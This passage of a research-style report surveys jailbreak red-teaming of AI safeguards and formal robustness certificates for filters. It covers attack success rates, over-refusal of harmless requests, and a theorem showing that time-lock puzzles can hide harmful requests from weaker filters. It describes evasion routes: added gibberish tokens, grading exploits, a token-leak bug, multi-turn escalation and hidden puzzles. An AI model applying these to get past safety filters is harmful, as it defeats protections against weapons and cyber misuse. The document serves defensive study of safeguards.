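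The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It also blocked over 95% of a set of prepared jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the paid participants spent their 4,700 hours attacking only the prototype, so their results don't measure the practical version's security.

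In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams won a total of $55,000, one for a universal jailbreak that passed all eight levels of the challenge.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had exposed weaknesses in judging requests and answers separately, so the new filter judges them together. To save computation, a simple probe first checks the guarded model's internal activity and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. The table compares this production version with three earlier ones. A "serious jailbreak" here is one that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected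 model would give.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a filter (production) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

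The fall in computation is very large, but the fall in serious jailbreaks is less certain because the counts are small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the prizes between some of the tests.

In about 1,736 hours of attempts, no participant found a jailbreak that got the production version to answer all eight questions. The one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. For the previous version, as with Zero Energy, the outcome depended on who was searching. Participants in the bounty programme also found no jailbreak that got all eight questions answered, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

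Cunningham and colleagues also report encouraging evidence on layering. On past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a filter's than two filters' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a filter worked better than combining two filters. The probe failed on different attacks than the filter did, and it adds almost no computation.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters and measured how well the model could still answer hard science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The size of the difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

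In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. It believes this was the first automated attack to beat Constitutional Classifiers. Earlier human attempts had produced only one complete success in more than 3,700 hours. The hours people have spent attacking a system are a weaker guide to its security once software can search for jailbreaks.

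### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the institute had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. The report also compares how long the institute's own experts needed to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

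The figures since then mostly concern hacking, a different domain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a report on testing published with the model in April 2026, says that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented AISI from checking the final set-up. In separate campaigns with outside testers, the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that those testers had found and confirmed. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the known jailbreaks, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

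For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one A100 chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found some in every round of testing before the launch, a few of them within hours, according to an account of the system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and patched the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A few weeks later, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had patched the model in between and FAR.AI's attacks didn't adapt to its replies, but FAR.AI's result alone would make the model look more secure than it was.

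Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as a method that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic added that someone would probably find one eventually, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. CybersecAsia reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak soon after the launch, and that the discovery led to a government order and a temporary shutdown.

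OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks. It bases this on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. The work on GPT-5.6 had concentrated on the filters around the model, while OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra it invested further in the model's own training. Gray Swan's benchmark gives failure rates per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be converted into expert hours, so they don't extend AISI's series.

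### Does more effort mean more security?

The UK government called the change from minutes to hours "a roughly 40-fold improvement". A sceptic would reply that each figure measures only how long one team took with that year's methods, and a better method could bring the time back down.

There is good evidence that some of the improvement is real. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but ten minutes on other harmful requests. The model's general ability can't explain the gap, since it was the same model in both cases. The most likely cause is the extra protection the developer had added for biology. AISI's report supports this explanation, as it finds that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

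The figure of 40 is much less certain than the direction of the change. It comes from one measurement on each of two models, and the time to a first success depends heavily on luck. If testers succeed at a constant rate per hour, a measured ratio of 40 is compatible, at 90% confidence, with any true ratio from about 2 to 760. The later figures can't narrow that range because they concern hacking instead of biology.

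Only the first attacker has to spend time finding a jailbreak. The ten-minute result was quick because somebody else had already found the jailbreak and published it. If the seven-hour jailbreak leaked, the next attacker might need only minutes, until the developer noticed and fixed it. Security therefore depends on how quickly developers find and fix jailbreaks, as well as on how long new ones take to discover. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says has real drawbacks.

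The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because vulnerability depends on how much effort the threat model allows the attacker. The best-protected models have probably become much less vulnerable on biological questions to attackers who will spend only ten minutes. They were still highly vulnerable at the end of 2025 to an expert with a full working day, since AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. A safeguard that takes an expert a day to break will stop many impulsive or unskilled people, but it won't stop an organised group with a few skilled members.

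### How the tests differ from real attacks

Testers have some advantages over real attackers. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and the written reasoning of its monitors. Participants in the first Constitutional Classifiers test learned which of their answers had met the standard, and most could then try again. A real attacker without scientific training often could not tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

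Testers have much less time than attackers. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that no outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks before release. The public can attack a model for as long as it is available. OpenAI said GPT-5 had gone through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, but SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it after its release.

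Prizes can also lead participants to stop searching early. Anthropic's bounty paid out once an answer was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so participants had no financial reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

Developers usually decide what to test and what to publish. A 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center criticizes this arrangement, in which developers measure safety privately against their own standards and have no obligation to release the results. This makes it hard to compare one company's thousands of hours of red-teaming with another's.

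### What counts as a success

The grading was the weakest part of the first Constitutional Classifiers test. Language models compared each answer with a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited this grading instead of beating the filters, by obtaining answers that scored well but were much less useful than their scores suggested. This kind of error makes a system look less secure than it is, whereas FAR.AI's judges missed some successful attacks and so made systems look more secure than they were.

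One report in that test did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the software around the filters, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after a filter had flagged an answer. They didn't count the jailbreak against the classifiers, which is fair in a study of classifiers, but it was a successful attack on the whole system because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

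Most of these tests look only for universal jailbreaks. Willison, a software developer, wrote at the time that a jailbreak that worked on some of the ten questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, in line with their most successful participant. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is then

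$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The result assumes that the attacker needs help with every step. A trained chemist who needs help with only one has a 60% chance of success. The universal standard therefore suits a threat model of unskilled attackers but understates the danger from skilled ones. The steps also may not be independent, since a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely than average to work on the next.

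Whether a model has been jailbroken can depend on how "jailbreak" is defined, as a dispute over Fable 5 shows. Shortly after the model's launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only talked the model out of its own refusals, without getting past the separate filters that guard against the worst harms. It also said that some of the outputs came from another model and that the rest contained only public information. If a jailbreak is any answer that the model should have refused, Pliny may well have found one. Anthropic counts only answers that give meaningful help with something like a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Its definition is closer to what matters for safety, but outsiders can't easily check whether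 an answer meets it.

### The price in blocked harmless requests

A filter that refuses everything blocks every attack, so an attack success rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. Anthropic's filters have clearly improved on this measure. Its prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and an improved version covering the same types of weapon refused about 1.74%. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, its production filters flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

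A low average flag rate across all traffic can hide a high rate for the few users who ask about toxins or pathogens. If one request in 200 concerned these subjects and they drew all the flags, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filters stopped one in ten of them. Sharma and colleagues found that their practical version increased wrongful refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

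The problem is harder in computer security, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. The outside advisers OpenAI consulted about GPT-5.5 wanted much legitimate research into software flaws to remain available, and suggested limiting the most sensitive work to verified defenders. Anthropic admits that many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad. It passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so that a request flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

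Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index that measures both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. The score is a weighted average of the two rates, with more weight on refusals. One of the index's five tests checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreak methods.

A single score is convenient for buyers, but it can hide the difference that matters for security. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% and answers 80% then scores 92.7%. A model that refuses 90% and answers 98% gets the same score, although it complies with ten times as many harmful requests. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second model for its staff, while a government worried about weapons would prefer the first.

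The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and downloadable models without any filters around them, which matches what an attacker would face. So far it uses only common jailbreak methods, but Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones. Artificial Analysis also chose to begin with harmful requests that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Refusing these hinders honest users relatively little, so the trade-off between preventing misuse and helping honest users is probably worse for requests to find flaws in software.

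## What a robustness certificate guarantees

The result of a red-teaming exercise depends on who did the attacking. A certificate doesn't, because it is a proof that covers every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. Let $f$ be the system, $x$ an input, $S(x)$ a set of inputs related to $x$, and $C$ a condition on the output. A certificate for $x$ proves that

$$C\bigl(f(x')\bigr)\ \text{holds for every}\ x' \in S(x).$$

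For an image classifier, $x$ might be a photograph of a stop sign. $S(x)$ would then be every picture whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most a small amount, and $C$ would be the condition that the classifier still labels the picture "stop sign". For a chatbot's input filter, $x$ might be a harmful request, $S(x)$ would be every version of that request with up to 20 tokens added at the end, and $C$ would be the condition that the filter blocks it.

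Each certificate covers a single input $x$. To describe a whole system, researchers report its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which the output is correct and provably stays correct throughout $S(x)$. If a filter has a certified accuracy of 92% on a set of harmful requests, no attack inside $S$ can get more than 8% of them through. This bound holds only for threat models whose attacks all lie inside $S$.

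### Calculating what a network can output

The direct way to get a certificate is to work out the range of a network's possible outputs. Networks alternate weighted sums with simple nonlinear units. The most studied unit is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could take.

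Consider a network with one input $x$, one ReLU unit and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) - x.$$

Suppose $S$ contains every $x$ from $-1$ to 1, and $C$ requires $y \le 1.5$, where $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$. The ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, and $-x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so interval bounds give $-1 \le y \le 2$. The upper bound is too loose to prove $C$, because an output of 2 would need $x = 1$ in the first term and $x = -1$ in the second. $C$ is nevertheless true. If $x$ is at least 0, the two terms cancel and $y = 0$. If $x$ is negative, $y = -x$, which is at most 1.

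Such errors multiply with depth. Suppose one layer turns $a$ and $b$ into $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next layer adds and subtracts those two numbers and halves the results. The outputs are $a$ and $b$ again. But if $a$ and $b$ both lie between $-1$ and 1, the interval bounds on the sum and the difference are $\pm 2$, and so are the bounds on the final outputs. Each such pair of layers doubles the bounds, so after ten pairs they are $\pm 1{,}024$, even though the outputs still lie between $-1$ and 1.

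Better methods keep track of how quantities depend on each other. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes zonotopes, which express each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables. In the last example, $a+b$ and $a-b$ share the variables $a$ and $b$, so the second layer recovers the exact ranges. A ReLU is harder because its graph bends, but straight lines can limit it. Between $-1$ and 1, $\max(0,x)$ never exceeds $(x+1)/2$, so in the one-unit network

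$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - x = \frac{1-x}{2} \le 1,$$

which proves $C$.

In larger networks, every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds some slack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls a method conservative if it either finds a proof or gives no answer. Such a method may give no answer even when no attack exists. An exact method always determines whether $S$ contains a violation. Splitting each uncertain ReLU into two cases, one for positive input and one for negative, can make a conservative method exact. With $n$ uncertain units there can be $2^n$ cases, though a good verifier rules out many of them together.

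### How large a network verifiers can handle

No known method avoids this growth in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as many well-known problems. One is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

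A ReLU network can encode such a puzzle. Each input $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The quantity $x_i - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)$ is zero only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out values in between. For the clause "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", the quantity $1 - \max(0, 1-a-b-c)$ is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some permitted input makes every clause equal 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can.

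This result concerns the hardest networks, and many real ones are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The contest included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 tools solved them all.

The contest's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG16, an image classifier. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG16. Some allowed only one pixel to change, and others all 150,528 input values. Smaller networks can still be hard to verify. Another benchmark used transformers, the type of network behind language models, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The attacker could change each input value by at most 1/255 of its range, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200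 properties within the time limit. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

The largest language models that anyone can download have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the contest's small transformers.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem of size by certifying a different classifier. They add random noise to a picture many times, run the original network on each noisy copy and return the most common label. Suppose the network gives label $A$ to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p_A$ is more than half. Then the vote provably stays $A$ for every change to the picture whose Euclidean length is less than

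$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$ and $R \approx 1.16$. A change of length 1.0 can move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or move 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The proof works because changing the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the vote can move. If the change has length $r$, then even the worst network consistent with $p_A$ still gives label $A$ with probability

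$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 1.0 leaves $A$ with at least 63% of the vote, and the guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 1.16. The argument does not depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to a network of any size.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so this guarantee is statistical. If 299 random noisy copies all get label $A$, the binomial limit used earlier for failed attacks gives $p_A \ge 0.99$ with 95% confidence, and the radius of 1.16 has the same confidence. The assumptions behind that limit were doubtful for red-teaming, but they hold here because the defender generates the noise and can draw independent samples from the right distribution. The theorem then covers any perturbation an attacker chooses within the radius.

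The remaining risk is an unlucky sample. At 95% confidence, someone who certifies 10,000 pictures should allow for up to 500 unfounded certificates. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 688 copies instead of 299. Increasing the radius takes far more. With $\sigma = 0.5$, complete agreement among 1,000 copies supports a radius of 1.37, while complete agreement among 100,000 supports only about 2.0.

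More noise also increases the radius, but it makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best classifier for radius 0.5 correctly classified 67% of unaltered pictures and had a certified accuracy of 49%. For radius 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%, so the proof does not rule out errors on the other 88% of pictures under attack.

### Erase-and-check

This kind of smoothing suits pictures, where a small change in a pixel's value makes a small change in the image. Text has no equivalent, and an attacker who wants a harmful answer doesn't care whether the prompt looks odd. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) instead defines $S$ by how much text the attacker adds. At the time, automated attacks often worked by adding about 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request.

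Erase-and-check runs an ordinary filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit $d$. If the filter flags any version, the method blocks the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds seven tokens to a harmful request. The version with seven tokens erased is the original request, so the attacker's tokens can't affect the filter's result on that version. If the filter flags the plain request, erase-and-check must therefore also block the request with any ending of up to $d$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover all of the roughly $10^{94}$ possible endings of length 20.

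Kumar and colleagues extended the method to text that the attacker adds elsewhere. The same argument works as long as one of the erased versions lacks exactly the text the attacker added, but the number of versions can grow enormously.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check for a 100-token prompt, erasing up to 20 |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 1,800 |
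| Scattered anywhere | About $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

Even with a small, fast filter, checking a prompt for up to four scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds on average, and for six it took 28 seconds.

The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, so Kumar and colleagues could measure it without running any attack. It was 92% for a filter based on the language model Llama 2 and 100% for a small classifier they trained for the task. The theorem gives no protection for the 8% of plain requests that Llama 2 missed. The classifier was tested on 120 requests similar to its training data. That result gives 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 97.5% on requests of that kind, but sets no lower limit for other kinds.

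Extra checks also create extra chances of a false alarm, but in tests against added endings, the method wrongly blocked at most 3% of harmless prompts with either filter. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts, but the filters' errors were far from independent. Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when the method also had to erase blocks from the middle.

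### Later certificates for language models

SmoothLLM applies the voting idea to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If each of $N$ copies independently defeats the jailbreak with probability $\alpha$, the defence holds with probability

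$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For ten copies, this is 95% if $\alpha = 0.7$ but only 37% if $\alpha = 0.4$. The calculation of $\alpha$ assumes that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) objects that this assumption rarely holds. In its tests of two known types of attack, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop straight to zero. It therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters change. This is more realistic, but an attacker can still choose text that violates it. For example, a jailbreak written as a persuasive story may still work despite many spelling mistakes.

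A certificate can avoid this premise by limiting how many tokens the attacker changes. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random parts of the user's text and combine the results from many copies. In a simplified version, suppose the defence keeps 10 random tokens out of 100 and the attacker has changed 5. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

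$$\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 58\%.$$

The attack has no effect on those copies, so it can move the vote by at most 42 percentage points. If 95% of copies of the original request led to a refusal, at least 53% still do under attack, and the majority holds. With six changed tokens, the guaranteed share falls to 47%, below a majority, so the certificate fails.

Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. Both figures are test measurements, not certified rates.

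*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried to certify filters over whole regions of harmful content. It drew boxes in the space of numbers that a classifier computes from a text, and checked whether everything in each box scored above the threshold for "harmful". The check is exact and fast because increasing any one number always moves the final score in the same direction, so the lowest score in a box is always at a corner that a program can find one coordinate at a time. The paper tested three classifiers of toxic language, the largest built on an 8-billion-parameter model, and every set of boxes contained a region that the classifier would pass as safe. These results don't directly provide attacks, since there may be no text that produces the numbers in those regions.

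### Proofs from understanding a network

Verifiers usually treat a network only as a series of arithmetic operations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) investigates whether knowing how the network works can shorten the proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. The paper studies single-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

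If a network has finitely many possible inputs, a computer can prove how accurate it is by running it on all of them, without anyone needing to understand how it works. For lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this takes $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, runs, and each additional number in the list multiplies the work by 64. If the network works by giving the most weight to the largest number and copying it to the output, a program could instead check how much more weight it gives one number than another for each of the $64^2 = 4{,}096$ ordered pairs. The program could then use the results to derive a bound on accuracy for lists of any length.

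*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. Nobody has to trust the explanation, because a bad one weakens the bound or lengthens the proof but never produces a false guarantee. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding gives shorter proofs.

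The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call "compounding structureless errors". Any explanation leaves out parts of the weights that look like noise. A proof has to assume that all of this noise does as much damage as possible at the same time, so the allowances accumulate much as interval bounds do. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for heuristic estimates of what the noise typically does, but the result would no longer be a proof.

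Even a compact proof of this kind bounds only average accuracy, which measures reliability rather than security. A network proven right on at least 99.9% of the 16.8 million lists could still fail on nearly 16,800 of them.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a part of a network keeps its role when the input changes slightly. They examined two components of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified both components as detecting repeated words. For very small changes, Zhang and colleagues could prove that one component kept its focus on the same word in all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the other in only one sentence. Their results for the whole model are less rigorous because they include an error term estimated by sampling.

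This experiment changes the numbers that represent each token. According to Zhang and colleagues' calibration, typical changes cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. $S$ therefore contains no text except the original, so researchers can use the certificate to learn how a model works, but it does not cover any other prompt that an attacker could type.

### How a certified safeguard can fail

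Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer on the main set of problems. Many of these answers were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs, and a late software bug caused most of them. But false proofs are harder to detect. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, compared with 123 for the next best tool. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the benchmark would be a poor test for false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

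Rounding also causes errors. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. As a technical remedy for these faults, the organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that others can check, so who wrote the tool would matter much less. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, was built largely by Anthropic's Claude over two months and recorded no incorrect answers.

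A correct proof gives no protection against attacks outside $S$. Rewording or translating a harmful request changes nearly every token, so neither erase-and-check nor a limit on changed tokens covers the result. If rewording succeeds on 60% of requests, the system's vulnerability is at least 60%, whatever the certificate guarantees about added endings.

Ideally, $S$ would contain every request with the same meaning, but nobody has an exact definition of that set. One benchmark in the competition approximates it. Its designers generated variations of sentences, converted each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around each group. The verifiers then had to prove that a small classifier gave every point in the box the right label. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover new wordings that fall outside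 the boxes, and some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence. For some models, theorems show that no efficient filter can catch every harmful request.

The proof also does not help if the specification is wrong. For example, the 8% of harmful requests that Llama 2 misjudged get through without any attack, even though the erase-and-check theorem is true, because the proof relies on the filter's judgement of what is harmful. Widening $S$ or rechecking the proof would not fix this. Fixing it requires a better filter, and only testing can measure the improvement.

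The specification can also fail in long conversations, because $C$ is a condition on single messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe through a series of messages, each acceptable on its own. A filter could have a valid certificate for every message and judge each one correctly, and the conversation could still end in a harmful answer. The paper proposes scoring the conversation as a whole.

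A certificate for a whole conversation is much weaker than one for a single turn. If the guaranteed chance of staying safe is $p$ on each turn, whatever came before, the guarantee for $k$ turns is $p^k$. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, point out that 95% per turn gives only 60% over 10 turns and 36% over 20. They prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, such as that a conversation well inside safe territory tends to stay there. In one example with 20 turns, such assumptions raise the guarantee from 12% to 24%. Liu and colleagues estimate the numerical values for these assumptions by sampling conversations.

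Their guarantee covers an attacker who changes up to five characters in each message. They also tested six models against an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, and the models stayed safe 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the bound required. But this attack lies outside $S$, so the guarantee doesn't cover it and the result is only empirical.

Specifications for a model's answers are hard to write because they concern meaning. No formula defines which answers would help someone build a weapon. Rules about a model's tools and permissions, such as "The assistant never sends a file to an address outside the company", are much easier to state exactly, so proofs about them can start from a firmer specification.

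## Whether a filter weaker than the model can be relied on

Erase-and-check relies on its underlying filter to recognise a harmful request, and that filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects. A filter has to check every request, so it adds expense and delay for all users, most of whom ask for nothing harmful. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, and notes that models like GPT-5 are significantly larger. Filters are also easier to update than models. When someone discovers a jailbreak, a company can block the offending prompts without fully retraining the model (Quanta Magazine, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, 2025).

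Parameter counts understate the gap between a filter and the model it guards, because the model can also spend longer on a request. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) contrasts filters, which must decide quickly from a shallow look at the text, with models that can reason at length before answering.

So far in this report, a weak safeguard has meant one that attackers get past easily. A filter with less computing power than the model is weak in another sense, even if it stops every attack in a test. An attacker may be able to send a request that the model can understand but the filter can't.

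### The theorem on prompt filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, the original version of the same paper, asked whether efficient filters can always overcome this disadvantage. Their argument has five premises:

- The model is powerful, and some prompts get harmful answers from it.
- Innocent users send a wide variety of prompts, and a simple language model can imitate them.
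- The filter must let nearly all of these innocent prompts through. Otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.
- The filter's designers can train it on data and try prompts on the model, but the filter can't see the model's weights, and it runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is like a locked box that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computing first. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the idea in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. Their puzzle gives the solver a starting number $r$ and a large number $n$, and asks for

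$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which means squaring $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

The person who makes the puzzle has a shortcut. With $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker, who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$, can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which is 4, and get the same answer from $2^4 = 16$. If the puzzle requires a billion squarings and $n$ has 2,048 bits, the solver has to do all of them, while the maker needs at most a few thousand multiplications.

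Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to prove that a filter running much faster than the model can't always be relied on. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a way of generating hostile prompts that get harmful answers from it and that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. Each hostile prompt looks innocent but contains a puzzle with a harmful request locked inside. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The attacker and the model need no shared secret, so anyone could generate these prompts.

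If a filter can't tell hostile prompts from innocent ones, it must block both at nearly the same rate. If it blocks a share $b$ of innocent prompts, and its ability to distinguish the two kinds is at most a small number $\delta$, it blocks at most $b + \delta$ of the hostile ones. A filter that blocked 0.05% of innocent prompts would stop little more than 0.05% of these attacks, and to stop half of them it would have to block about half of the innocent prompts.

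Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem, because the constructed model behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues also consider a model that shares a secret key with attackers, in which case even a filter that runs for longer than the model fails. A filter that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them also fails if the hidden message can survive the rewriting.

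### The theorem on output filters

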